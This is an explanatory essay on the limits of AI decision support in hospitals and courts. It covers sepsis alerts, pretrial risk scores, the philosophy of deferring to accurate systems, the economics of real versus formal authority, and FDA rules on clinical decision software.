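# Limits on the scope and authority of AI decision support in hospitals and courts

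## What AI decision support is and who holds the decision

AI decision support is software that gives a person a prediction, score, ranking or recommendation for a decision that the person formally makes. Hospitals use it to flag patients who may be getting worse, for example with sepsis alerts, and to suggest diagnoses and draft notes. Courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to return for trial, and more recently have used AI to search and summarise legal material. A clinician or judge signs the decision and is responsible for it. The software can still shape much of what they decide, and whether that is welcome depends largely on how well it does the particular job.

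### The sepsis alert

Sepsis is a dysregulated response of the body to infection. It kills about 11 million people a year, and fluids and antibiotics do more good the earlier they start, so many American hospitals use software to monitor patients for it. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, is one of the most widespread. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports Epic's own count of 731 hospitals using the second version in August 2025. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a score between 0 and 100 for each patient in the emergency department or on a ward, using vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's electronic record. A score above the hospital's threshold triggers an alert.

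Who sees the alert varies from hospital to hospital. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the workflow for COMPOSER, a sepsis model used in two San Diego emergency departments. The alert goes to the nurse, because a physician with 15 or 20 patients may not have the right chart open. The nurse picks a reply, such as "No Infection Suspected" or "Will Notify MD Immediately", and so decides whether the physician hears of the alert. The physician examines the patient and decides whether to sign the order for antibiotics. A nurse can disagree with the alert in one click, and nurses closed about 6% of alerts without choosing a reply.

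### The pretrial score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool for people who are under arrest and awaiting trial. An American organisation, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), publishes its rules. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the tool uses nine facts, including the person's age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. It assigns points to each fact and converts the totals into a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Court staff usually look the facts up in local databases, but some entries require judgment, such as whether the current offence counts as violent. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits both scoring by hand and merging the three results into one score.

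What the judge receives depends on local policy. In New Jersey, staff follow the twelve steps of New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), which turn the scores and the charges into one recommendation. For a defendant who scores 4 on both scales, the matrix gives release at monitoring level 2, which means one phone call and one meeting a month. With the same scores, certain charges under the state's No Early Release Act raise that to level 3, and an additional listed weapons charge raises it to level 3 with home detention or electronic monitoring. For murder and some other charges, the recommendation is "No Release Recommended" whatever the scores are. A judge who rejects such a recommendation may therefore accept the prediction and disagree only with the policy applied to it.

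The judge makes and signs the decision. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *2014 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2014), the court must decide within 48 hours of the defendant's commitment to jail, and it considers the assessment together with whatever the prosecutor and the defendant offer. Disagreeing with the recommendation takes more work in court than on a hospital ward, because the New Jersey Legislature's *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2021) require a court that sets release terms contrary to the recommendation to explain why in the release document. A detention order needs written findings and reasons whether or not it follows the recommendation.

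### Kinds of output

The sepsis alert and the PSA's violence mark are flags. A flag leaves the reader to decide how to respond, but it doesn't show whether a case barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it, and someone else set that threshold. A score shows how high a case is, but the reader must decide how high is too high. This is harder than it looks because the threshold needed to catch the same share of cases can differ between hospitals. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the Epic score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With those thresholds, a patient who scored 20 would be flagged at Michigan but not at Emory.

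A ranking orders people relative to one another. If a hospital sorted a ward's patients by sepsis score, the list would determine which patient the nurse visits first, though on a quiet night even that patient might be well. The nurse would still decide how many patients to visit and what to do for them.

When a system recommends a single action, the person accepts or rejects it, so the wording of the recommendation matters. New Jersey's framework once recommended that the highest-risk defendants not be released, or else be released on stringent conditions. According to *State v. C.W.*, a New Jersey appellate opinion, court administrators dropped this two-part format in 2017 and explained that they had never meant the options to be equal and that detention was the preferred one.

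Drafted text goes further because it supplies the reasons as well as the result. The decision-maker still has to check the draft, which can take nearly as long as writing it and is easy to skimp on. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) reports that two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, blamed faulty rulings issued under their names on AI tools that their staff had used.

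When software carries out an action itself, nobody has a decision left to make in the individual case. New Jersey's automated court-date reminders, for example, go to everyone on release without anyone approving each one. Such software is not decision support in the strict sense. It is at the far end of the scale, and a recommendation that everyone always accepts comes close to it.

### Rules, scores and language models

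The oldest systems apply rules that people wrote down. Early sepsis alerts fired when a patient met a fixed clinical checklist or had low blood pressure, and New Jersey's charge-based steps work the same way. Anyone can read such a rule and see why it fired, but it can still be inaccurate. Boussina and colleagues report that the early alerts sometimes sped up tests or antibiotics but produced many false alarms and did not improve patient outcomes.

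Statistical systems take their weights from past cases. The PSA is a simple one, a table of points that is easy enough to add up on paper. The first Epic model was a regression, which is also a weighted sum. The second Epic model combines many small decision trees, and COMPOSER is a neural network. The more complex models can pick up patterns that a points table misses, but it is harder for a clinician to work out how they reached a given score. All of them produce a risk score, an estimate from group data of how likely a person is to have a given outcome.

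Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and the AI features of legal databases, produce text in answer to almost any request, so their accuracy on one task is a poor guide to their accuracy on another. They also make errors in fluent prose. In a recent survey, one federal judge reported that a law clerk had, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on a question she had already researched, and that ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake.

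### Competence and how to measure it

Competence here means how reliably a system performs one defined task for a defined population and setting. Four measures of it come up often.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system catches. For sepsis, it is the share of patients with the condition who set off the alert. Specificity is the share of unaffected people for whom the system correctly raises no alert. Calculating either one requires knowing the outcome, which a nurse looking at an alert does not know. The nurse needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. It can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are fairly high, because most patients do not have sepsis, and a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. When the second Epic model was set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the hospital visits it flagged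 involved sepsis.

Calibration is how closely the risks a system reports match how often the outcomes occur. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of a hundred patients a 20% risk of an illness, about twenty of them get it. A tool can rank people correctly by risk and still be badly calibrated. The PSA's scores run from 1 to 6 and are not percentages, so a judge who sees a 4 needs to know how often people with that score miss court in the judge's county.

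Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tested the PSA in one South Dakota county and found that the missed-court score did not distinguish lower-risk from higher-risk people there. The new-arrest score did so fairly well. Both scores predicted better for white people than for Native American people. Because accuracy can differ by score, place and group of defendants, nobody can check a claim that the PSA is accurate unless it specifies all three.

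### Authority, scope and the two mismatches

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. It can come from law, a licence, an office or an institution's rules. The physician has this authority over the antibiotics and the judge has it over release, but neither piece of software has any. Competence does not create formal authority, though philosophers dispute whether superior accuracy ought to count towards it.

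Real authority is actual influence over what happens, regardless of who holds the formal right to decide. The San Diego nurses did not prescribe, but much depended on their replies. For an 80-year-old man with a given state of health, the study's estimated time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse chose to notify the physician and 14.5 hours if the nurse chose "No Infection Suspected". Every patient in that analysis met the study's definition of sepsis. Some of the gap probably reflects how ill the patients looked, which the statistical adjustment could capture only roughly, but the reply very likely made some difference.

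A system's scope is the tasks, population, setting and actions for which an institution may use it. The hospitals in the study by Wong and colleagues tuned the second Epic model on adult inpatients, so their tests don't cover a children's ward. The PSA estimates what people do before trial, so a judge who used it to set a prison term would also be using it outside its scope. Some software enforces part of its scope automatically. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, which marks a patient unlike those in its training data as "indeterminate" and makes no prediction.

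That is close to escalation, in which the system hands a case to a person instead of settling it. (Hospital staff also use "escalate" in a different sense, for when a nurse calls a doctor.) It only counts as escalation if someone learns that the result was indeterminate. If an indeterminate result just produced no alert, the bedside nurse could not tell it from a low risk.

An override is a decision by the responsible person that departs from the recommendation. A judge who releases someone marked "No Release Recommended" has clearly overridden the recommendation. Overrides are harder to identify on a hospital ward, because an alert recommends attention to the patient, not a treatment. A physician who examines the patient and withholds antibiotics has arguably followed the alert.

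An AI system can have more real authority than its competence warrants, or a good system can have too little. After COMPOSER went live, deaths among sepsis patients ran 1.9 percentage points below the level that Boussina and colleagues projected without it. The figure is only suggestive, because this was a before-and-after comparison with no control group and only one of the two sites showed a clear fall. If the effect is real, each correct alert that went no further than the nurse was a lost chance to help a patient. But giving the alerts more weight would not obviously have been better, because the nurses also kept false alerts from reaching physicians.

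Conversely, a weak system may settle outcomes. Suppose a county with a missed-court score as poor as Pennington County's adopted New Jersey's rule that a 6 on that scale leads, in most cases, to "No Release Recommended". The judge would keep every formal power, but a crowded docket and the need to write an explanation for each departure could easily make the recommendation determinative, meaning that the decision would have been different without it. Calling such scores "advisory" doesn't establish how often judges follow them, which is an empirical question.

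A tool's low influence on decisions is not in itself cause for alarm. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, cites a health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload and alert fatigue as much as to the model. It is sensible for staff to ignore a tool that is mostly wrong, but they will then also ignore it when it is right.

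### What hospitals and courts share

Hospitals and courts both apply knowledge about groups to one person, often under time pressure and through intermediaries, who are nurses in hospitals and pretrial staff in courts. Managers who never meet the patient or the defendant choose the thresholds.

Hospitals and courts differ in what can be checked afterwards. A blood culture and the next two days on the ward will often show whether an alert was right, but a judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have come back. The judge also owes public reasons to the defendant and to any court of appeal, and "the score was high" is a weak reason for holding someone who has not been convicted. The legal question also includes a value judgment that a forecast cannot settle. New Jersey's test is whether release would "reasonably assure" appearance and public safety, and citizens and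 judges disagree about how much risk is reasonable when avoiding it means taking away someone's liberty. Medicine involves value judgments too, but the patient can usually take part in them.

### How many physicians and judges use AI

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 American physicians in January and February. Of these, 72% named at least one use of AI. The headline figure of 81% counts "any awareness or use", which includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. Most of the use was for paperwork and reading. 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, while 17% used it for help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Physicians reported on their own practice, so the survey may well miss tools such as a sepsis score running in the background of a hospital's record system.

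The best recent figures on judges' use of AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The survey went to a random sample of 502 American federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. Only 4.5% said they used AI to "inform decisions", and 1.8% (two judges) to "make decisions". These figures are rough, because fewer than a quarter of the judges replied and some may have been embarrassed to answer candidly. About one respondent in four had no official policy on AI use by chambers staff.

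UNESCO (2024) reported that 44% of "judicial operators", a broader group than judges, already used tools such as ChatGPT for work in a worldwide 2023 survey, while 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. The surveys of judges and judicial operators cover research and writing tools, so they do not measure how many judges see a risk score when they decide on release.

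## Whether being more accurate gives a right to decide

Suppose a sepsis model becomes better than a hospital's physicians at telling who has sepsis. One argument for then letting the model decide who gets antibiotics is that anyone who wants to get a particular question right should adopt the answer of a system that is right about it more often than they are. On this argument, a person who always adopts the system's answer adds only delay, so the institution should let the system decide.

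Philosophers have debated for decades whether someone else's greater accuracy is a reason to defer to them, mostly with governments and human experts in mind. Whether a reason to defer also creates a right to decide is a separate question, and the argument from accuracy to authority is weakest at that step.

### Raz on following an authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He wanted to explain how it could be rational to obey someone instead of acting on one's own judgment. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is normally legitimate for a person if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working out alone what those reasons require. For example, people already have reason to pay a fair share towards public goods, but few could calculate that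 share, so they do better by paying what a competent tax authority asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out the thesis and its critics' objections.

Raz adds the preemption thesis, which holds that an authority's directive replaces the person's own reasons on the matter instead of being weighed alongside them. Bustamante (2021) explains in *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* that a good directive already sums up the reasons behind it, so anyone who weighs it together with those reasons counts them twice. A physician makes this mistake if she treats a sepsis alert and a high lactate result as two separate signs of sepsis when the model used the lactate result to produce the alert.

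Authority of this kind covers only the people who would do better by following it, and only the matters on which they would. A sepsis model could have authority over a first-year resident about who has sepsis, but not over an intensive-care specialist, and not about who can go home. Raz also requires an authority to base its directives on the reasons that apply to the people who follow them, which he calls the dependence thesis. If anyone treats the PSA's score as an instruction to detain, it meets this requirement poorly, because the judge has to weigh the defendant's liberty, which is not among the nine facts the tool uses.

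In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) examines two more of Raz's conditions for legitimate authority. The first, from Raz's later work, is that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects", although Kirby finds other passages that point the opposite way. If Raz was right about this, a model whose accuracy nobody has checked has no authority over the physicians who use it, however accurate it is. The American Medical Association has a similar principle, that an AI tool's authority must be earned through evidence. The second condition is that deciding well must be more important than deciding for oneself, which isn't always the case. For example, a man should choose his own friends even if a team of government psychologists might choose them better.

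### Zagzebski on believing an authority

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from action to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she says the book's purpose is to defend belief on authority, including the teaching authority of the Catholic Church, even for people who accept the modern value of autonomy. Her version of the preemption thesis is that learning what an authority believes gives me a reason to believe it too, and that reason replaces all my others on the question. I am justified in treating a source this way if I conscientiously judge that I will do better by believing it than by trying to work out the answer myself. The review of *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense. A sepsis model would therefore not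 need beliefs or intentions to qualify.

According to what philosophers call the track-record argument, people should replace their own reasons with an authority's view rather than just give that view a lot of weight. Popowicz (2021) explains the thinking in *Doctor Knows Best*: a person who mixes in their own reasons ends up with a different degree of confidence from the authority's, and since the authority knows better, that probably moves them away from the truth. For example, suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a physician on 70, with unrelated errors. They disagree on 34 questions, of which the system gets 27 right and the physician 7. If she always adopts the system's answer, she gets 90 right. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, picked at random, she gets about 80.

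The same figures show how preemption can lose correct decisions. If the physician could tell which seven disagreements she was right about, she would get 97 cases right. Much of the dispute over preemption is about whether people can reliably recognize such cases.

### Noticing that an authority is wrong

Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher who works on testimony, criticizes preemption on the grounds that someone who has set aside all their own reasons has no way to notice when the authority has gone wrong. A cult member who follows the rule faithfully will keep believing a leader whose claims become more and more outrageous. In *To preempt or not to preempt*, Lackey concludes that people should neither always replace their own reasons with an authority's nor always add the two together.

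Defenders of preemption reply that it replaces a person's own reasons on the question but not their evidence about the source. A nurse can defer to the model on who has sepsis and still reject an alert because someone attached the blood-pressure cuff to the wrong patient. Raz similarly allowed people to disregard an authority's clear mistakes, which they can spot without reopening every question. He also held that an authority loses its power to bind when it exceeds its limits, but not when it makes a great mistake within them. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* also defends a narrower preemption thesis, which permits rational disagreement with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

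These replies work well for a system with a defined scope. If the hospital has tested a model on adult inpatients, staff can see that a child is outside its limits without judging whether the child has sepsis. The replies work less well for errors inside the scope. Bustamante discusses an objection from the legal philosopher Margaret Martin, who argues that nobody can check whether an authority is helping them act on their reasons without looking at the reasons that preemption tells them to ignore. An institution can partly avoid this problem by checking on everyone's behalf. A hospital could test its model on several thousand past cases so that its physicians would not have to reassess each alert. But the test needs an independent way of telling who had sepsis, and that usually includes physicians' own diagnoses. If every physician defers to the model, those diagnoses come to reflect its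 output, and the hospital is then testing the model partly against itself.

The main alternative is to treat the authority's view as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else, which philosophers call the total evidence view. In the example with 34 disagreements, weighing and replacing usually lead to the same answer, because the odds favour the system by 27 to 7. The answers can differ when the physician knows a further fact. That fact should change her mind if it is at least four times as likely to turn up when she is right as when the system is. A mislabelled blood sample could easily meet that threshold, but a vague feeling that the patient looks well probably couldn't.

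*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) turns the total evidence view into a rule for AI. Under this rule, users should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations: the question is outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise they should defer, even if their own reading of the case points the other way. Although it is based on the total evidence view, the rule is fairly close to preemption with a list of exceptions. It differs from Zagzebski's view mainly in the last exception, which lets users count their own evidence on the question.

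Opacity makes that exception harder to use. Lange points out that a physician who defers to an unexplained output gives up her own reasons and gets none in return. One reply is that reliability is enough, and that patients have always trusted doctors whose reasoning they couldn't follow. Reliability is a reasonable basis for believing an output, but to know whether the system missed something, the user has to know what information it had. Users can know a system's inputs without understanding how it combines them. A judge can read the PSA's nine facts and see that a defendant's new job is not one of them. Hardly anyone could say how a neural network weighs a patient's pulse against her white-cell count, but a hospital can still publish the list of inputs. If the family mentions that the patient has been confused since the morning and nobody has charted it, the nurse can be sure that the model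 did not use it.

### Whether AI can be an epistemic authority at all

An epistemic authority is a source whose judgment on a question someone has good reason to prefer to their own. Some philosophers hold that such an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. The philosopher Rico Hauswald disagrees in "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" (2025), arguing that what matters is being in a better position to supply reliable knowledge. Lange agrees with Hauswald. It seems obvious to him that some AI systems already play the role of an authority, so he thinks the stricter definition must be wrong because it excludes them.

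Lange does not conclude that people should replace their own judgment with an AI's. He argues that the standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI than for human experts, because users come to see a successful system as infallible and because its outputs show no hesitation or self-doubt. The second reason is too sweeping, since COMPOSER marks some patients as "indeterminate" and any risk score comes in degrees. The first is more worrying, though it is a psychological claim that only studies of users could settle. Lange also thinks that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, since they would need sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks, and a way for users to detect problems. He thinks the closest to qualifying are narrow medical-imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical validation.

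A more radical doubt starts from Popowicz's view that doctors' authority comes from their skill in medical practice, which lets them tell patients what counts as good evidence and how to reason about it. If medical practice involves looking for causes, and an AI system offers only reliable correlations, the system is the doctor's instrument and not a rival, however accurate it is. This argument suits treatment decisions better than triage. Choosing a treatment usually depends on what causes what, and a correlation can mislead badly. A nurse deciding which patient to see first needs an accurate ranking but doesn't need to know the cause.

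Hirmiz (2024), in *The epistemic role of AI decision support systems*, proposes dropping the comparison with human experts and classifying these systems as "epistemic nudges", which are neither superiors, inferiors nor peers of the clinician. The label fits alerts such as those for sepsis, which prompt someone to take another look. It seems less apt for a system that has repeatedly outperformed clinicians in tests on a well-defined question, because at some point its answer is a good reason to change one's mind, which is more than a prompt to look again.

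### Being an authority and being in authority

Even if all these objections fail and a system is an epistemic authority on who has sepsis, it wouldn't follow that the system may decide anything. In a 1973 essay, the political theorist R. B. Friedman distinguished being *an authority* from being *in authority*. A person who is an authority on a subject knows more about it than others, who therefore have reason to believe what that person says. A person in authority holds a position that carries the right to decide, and others have reason to go along with the decision even when they believe it is mistaken. People create such positions largely because they disagree about what to do and need someone to settle it.

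A football spectator with a replay may have a much better view of a tackle than the referee, but the referee's decision stands. Several sports introduced video review for a good reason, which was that replays were more accurate, but a replay could not overturn a decision until the rules changed to allow it.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall raised a similar objection to Raz. A client may well do better by following her financial adviser's instructions than by choosing her own investments. The adviser would then meet the normal justification thesis, but it would be odd to think that he could demand her obedience or hold her to account for ignoring him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two possible replies for Raz. The first is that people are free not to pursue wealth, so the adviser's instructions are conditional recommendations. The second is that this may be one of the cases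 in which deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. Both replies save Raz's theory by accepting that the adviser's better judgment about money gives him no power over his client.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to power the expert/boss fallacy. Knowing better than everyone else what should be done is not enough to make someone the boss. His main reason is that political power needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are.

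Estlund's argument has less force against a measured prediction than against a claim to know what is good for people, because the accuracy of a sepsis model is far easier to establish than anyone's political wisdom. A hospital can publish its figures, and a critic who rejects them without giving a reason isn't being reasonable. The argument regains some of that force when the measurement depends on a contested choice. The PSA's new-arrest score predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. Two reasonable people can agree on how well the score predicts arrests but disagree about whether it measures danger well.

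### The patient's values and the judge's reasons

In medicine, the distinction mainly protects the patient. A woman with advanced cancer may accept that the model is right about her sepsis and still refuse intensive care because she would rather die at home. She is deciding how to spend the rest of her life, and the model's accuracy about her body doesn't settle that. Raz's condition about deciding for oneself was meant for this kind of case. Popowicz similarly limits human doctors' authority, because he thinks patients have both preferences and evidence of their own to contribute. He recalls asking his dermatologist whether a new mattress might have caused his rash. "Forget about the mattress," the doctor said, and Popowicz found himself dropping the idea without learning what was wrong with it.

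The same condition gives much less support to the physician's claim to decide. It is valuable for people to run their own lives, but not comparably valuable for a physician to direct someone else's treatment as she thinks best. If a patient wants the treatment most likely to keep him alive, and the model is better than the physician at identifying it, her wish to use her own judgment is not a good reason to depart from the model's recommendation. Her claim has to rest on something else, such as her ability to find out what the patient wants, notice what is missing from the record, and answer for what happens.

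A judge is in the same position as the physician, because the liberty at stake is the defendant's. But the track-record argument has a special difficulty in court, because it requires a way to check whether past answers were right. Researchers can compare a forecast that a defendant will miss court with what the defendant did, at least if the defendant was released. No later event shows whether it was just to jail a person with a 30% chance of missing court, so no system can build up a record of getting that question right. A more accurate forecast gives the judge better information for the decision but does not settle it.

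Judges also have to explain their decisions. Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) criticises Zagzebski's preemption thesis, partly because people often turn to an authority to understand something. A person who replaces all their reasons with "the authority believes it" may end up with a true belief that they cannot explain. That may be good enough for a nurse with twelve patients, but it is a serious defect in a judge. She can use a score as evidence and still give the defendant proper reasons, unless the score has replaced all her other reasons.

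Another objection is that software cannot answer for its decisions. The philosopher Nathan Adams argues that a legitimate authority must be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what others have to do. Software does not recognise this responsibility, although the county that adopted it could. A defender of automated decisions might say that officials can answer for a scoring rule just as legislators answer for a tax table. This is plausible for rules that apply to everyone in the same way, but less so for deciding whether a particular defendant should spend the next three months in a cell, because the officials who chose the rule have never heard of him.

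### A right to a human decision

If accuracy does not give a system the right to decide, people may have a right to a human decision. Supporters of this right usually appeal to what happens in a hearing, where the defendant can speak to someone who can change her mind, has to consider his circumstances, and can be ashamed of treating him badly.

In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the complaint that machine decisions are not properly reasoned or individual, and harmful effects on others. He finds that none of them supports a general right. One difficulty is that human decisions often fall short in the same ways. A judge who gets through a bail hearing in a few minutes gives the defendant little chance to take part and even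 less explanation. She also relies on generalisations, perhaps unwritten, about people with long records. Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which a court could enforce.

Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision are persuasive if the right is meant to cover every decision. A person who applies for a parking permit loses little if no official reads the form. His doubts are less persuasive about detention and serious medical treatment, where someone also has to judge how much risk is acceptable, which calibration does not settle. Even if Huq is right that people have no general claim to a human decision-maker, that does not entitle the most accurate system to decide. The institution would still have to choose who or what decides, and defend its reasons.

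The right also poses a practical problem, because an institution can honour it merely by collecting a signature. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, argue that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and has real power to override the recommendation. Otherwise, the approval risks becoming a formality, and the person may take the blame for results they could not control. Their argument concerns laboratories, but it applies equally to a judge who has two minutes and a one-line recommendation.

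### How the right to decide and the actual decision come apart

In "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. They also explained how the two separate. For example, a manager might have the right to choose between projects that a subordinate has studied. If she has studied them too, she can overrule him. If she hasn't, and she thinks he wants roughly what she wants, her best move is to approve his proposal. The subordinate has then made the decision, although the manager kept the right to make it. This happens more often the busier she is.

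Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies this to AI and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep the final sign-off. The hospital version is easy to picture. A physician with 20 patients has every right to ignore an alert, but she can exercise that right sensibly only if she has examined the patient. (Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, applies the terms the other way round and associates the AI's superior information with formal authority. On Aghion and Tirole's account, information is what gives real authority.)

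The two economists also make real authority depend on whether interests coincide, which is hard to apply to software. A subordinate may want a promotion or an easy job, and his manager can allow for that. A system has no such interests, but the company that built it does, and that company chose what to optimise. Park describes three levels of control over a commercial language model: the vendor trains it, the organisation configures it, and the user asks the questions. In his experiments on business decisions, training a model on the vendor's chosen values made it much less able to change its recommendation when there was good reason to. A hospital that uses such a model for treatment advice might therefore pass some real authority to a company that has never seen its patients.

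### Why a less accurate person may keep the decision

"The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence" (2020), by Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, models an organisation that assigns a decision either to an AI system or to an employee who can learn more about the case by making an effort. The employee would rather avoid the effort, and the organisation cannot order it. If the AI decides, the employee has less reason to make the effort, because what they learn is less likely to change the decision. As Espinal Maya summarises the result, an organisation that wants the effort may keep the decision away from the AI even when the AI performs better.

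In an invented example, a hospital has 100 patients who might need antibiotics. For 90 of them, the record contains everything important. The other 10 have something important that only a careful bedside examination will reveal. The system makes the right decision for 81 of the 90 and 2 of the 10, for a total of 83. A physician who examines everyone but doesn't use the system is right about 72 of the 90 and 8 of the 10, for a total of 80, so the system is better on accuracy alone.

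Now suppose the physician sees the system's recommendation but makes the decision herself. If she examines everyone, follows the system when she finds nothing unusual, and otherwise goes by her own findings, she is right about 81 patients in the first group and 8 in the second, or 89 in total. The examinations correct six decisions. Suppose also that examining everyone is tiring enough that she will do it only if it corrects at least four decisions. Since it corrects six, she examines them.

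If the hospital instead gives the decision to the system, which is the more accurate decision-maker, the physician can still report what she finds, but perhaps only a third of her reports change the outcome. Her examinations would then correct two decisions, which isn't worth the effort to her, so she stops doing them. The hospital then gets 83 decisions right instead of 89.

A more accurate system can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose the vendor improves the system so that it is right about 5 of the 10 unusual patients and scores 86 by itself. The physician still has the right to decide, but examining everyone would correct only three decisions, so she signs whatever the system recommends. The number of correct decisions therefore falls from 89 to 86. Athey, Bryan and Gans reach a similar result in their model, where an organisation that wants effort from its staff may choose to invest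 less in the AI's reliability.

Basing hospital policy on this example would be rash. Physicians care about their patients and their reputations, and many would examine people regardless of who had the final say. The totals also leave out the time the examinations take. If the 100 examinations take 30 hours, those hours might save more lives elsewhere. The argument no longer holds once the system does as well on the unusual patients as a physician who examines them. The figures also depend on the physician recognising the unusual cases. If she also overrode the system in ordinary cases because she trusted her own reading of the chart, she would undo some of the benefit of the examinations.

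The result depends most on the hospital's inability to observe effort. If managers could check that a physician had examined the patient carefully, they could require the examination, enter the findings in the record, and leave the decision to a system that used them. In practice, they can see that a box was ticked much more easily than whether the examination was careful. Giving the physician the right to decide is one of the few ways they can motivate her to examine the patient carefully, and it works only while her findings can still change the outcome.

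## What the law reserves to clinicians

The law limits how a hospital can divide decisions between software and staff. In the United States, federal law regulates the companies that make medical software, and state law regulates many of the hospitals, clinicians and insurers that use it. Most of these rules depend on whether the software's output informs a clinician's decision or replaces it, and few set any standard of accuracy.

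### When decision support is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can be one. The maker of a device often needs the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support from these rules. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA (2026) explains that software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

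1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment that monitors the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and its maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

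The rule on inputs separates single results from continuous measurement. For example, one blood glucose result from the laboratory is medical information, but repeated readings from a glucose monitor are a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. The rule on recommendations excludes software that advises patients directly. It also excludes software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, because the FDA does not regard that as supporting the professional's judgment.

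Independent review matters most for the division of authority. The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how it was developed and tested, and what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. Software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease can qualify as a non-device if it shows how the patient matches a published guideline and the physician has time to consider it. The agency treats a tool trained on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram as a device, because the physician cannot see which data it took from the record or which variables led to the suggestion.

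None of the four criteria measures accuracy. A very accurate model may be a device because nobody can check its reasoning, and a mediocre one whose reasoning is well explained may be exempt. In effect, Congress substituted the clinician's review for the FDA's, but it let the Secretary of Health and Human Services end the exemption for a software function reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

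### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a particular disease. The agency replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 but still holds that a specific output or directive fails the criterion on recommendations. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends not to enforce the device requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion). For example, software may suggest one particular antibiotic for a physician to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

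In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) find it odd that the FDA did not simply broaden its reading of the statute. Developers get the same result for now, but the agency can withdraw its enforcement discretion whenever it thinks that necessary. The law firm Covington adds that the guidance does not explain how a developer should show that only one option is clinically appropriate.

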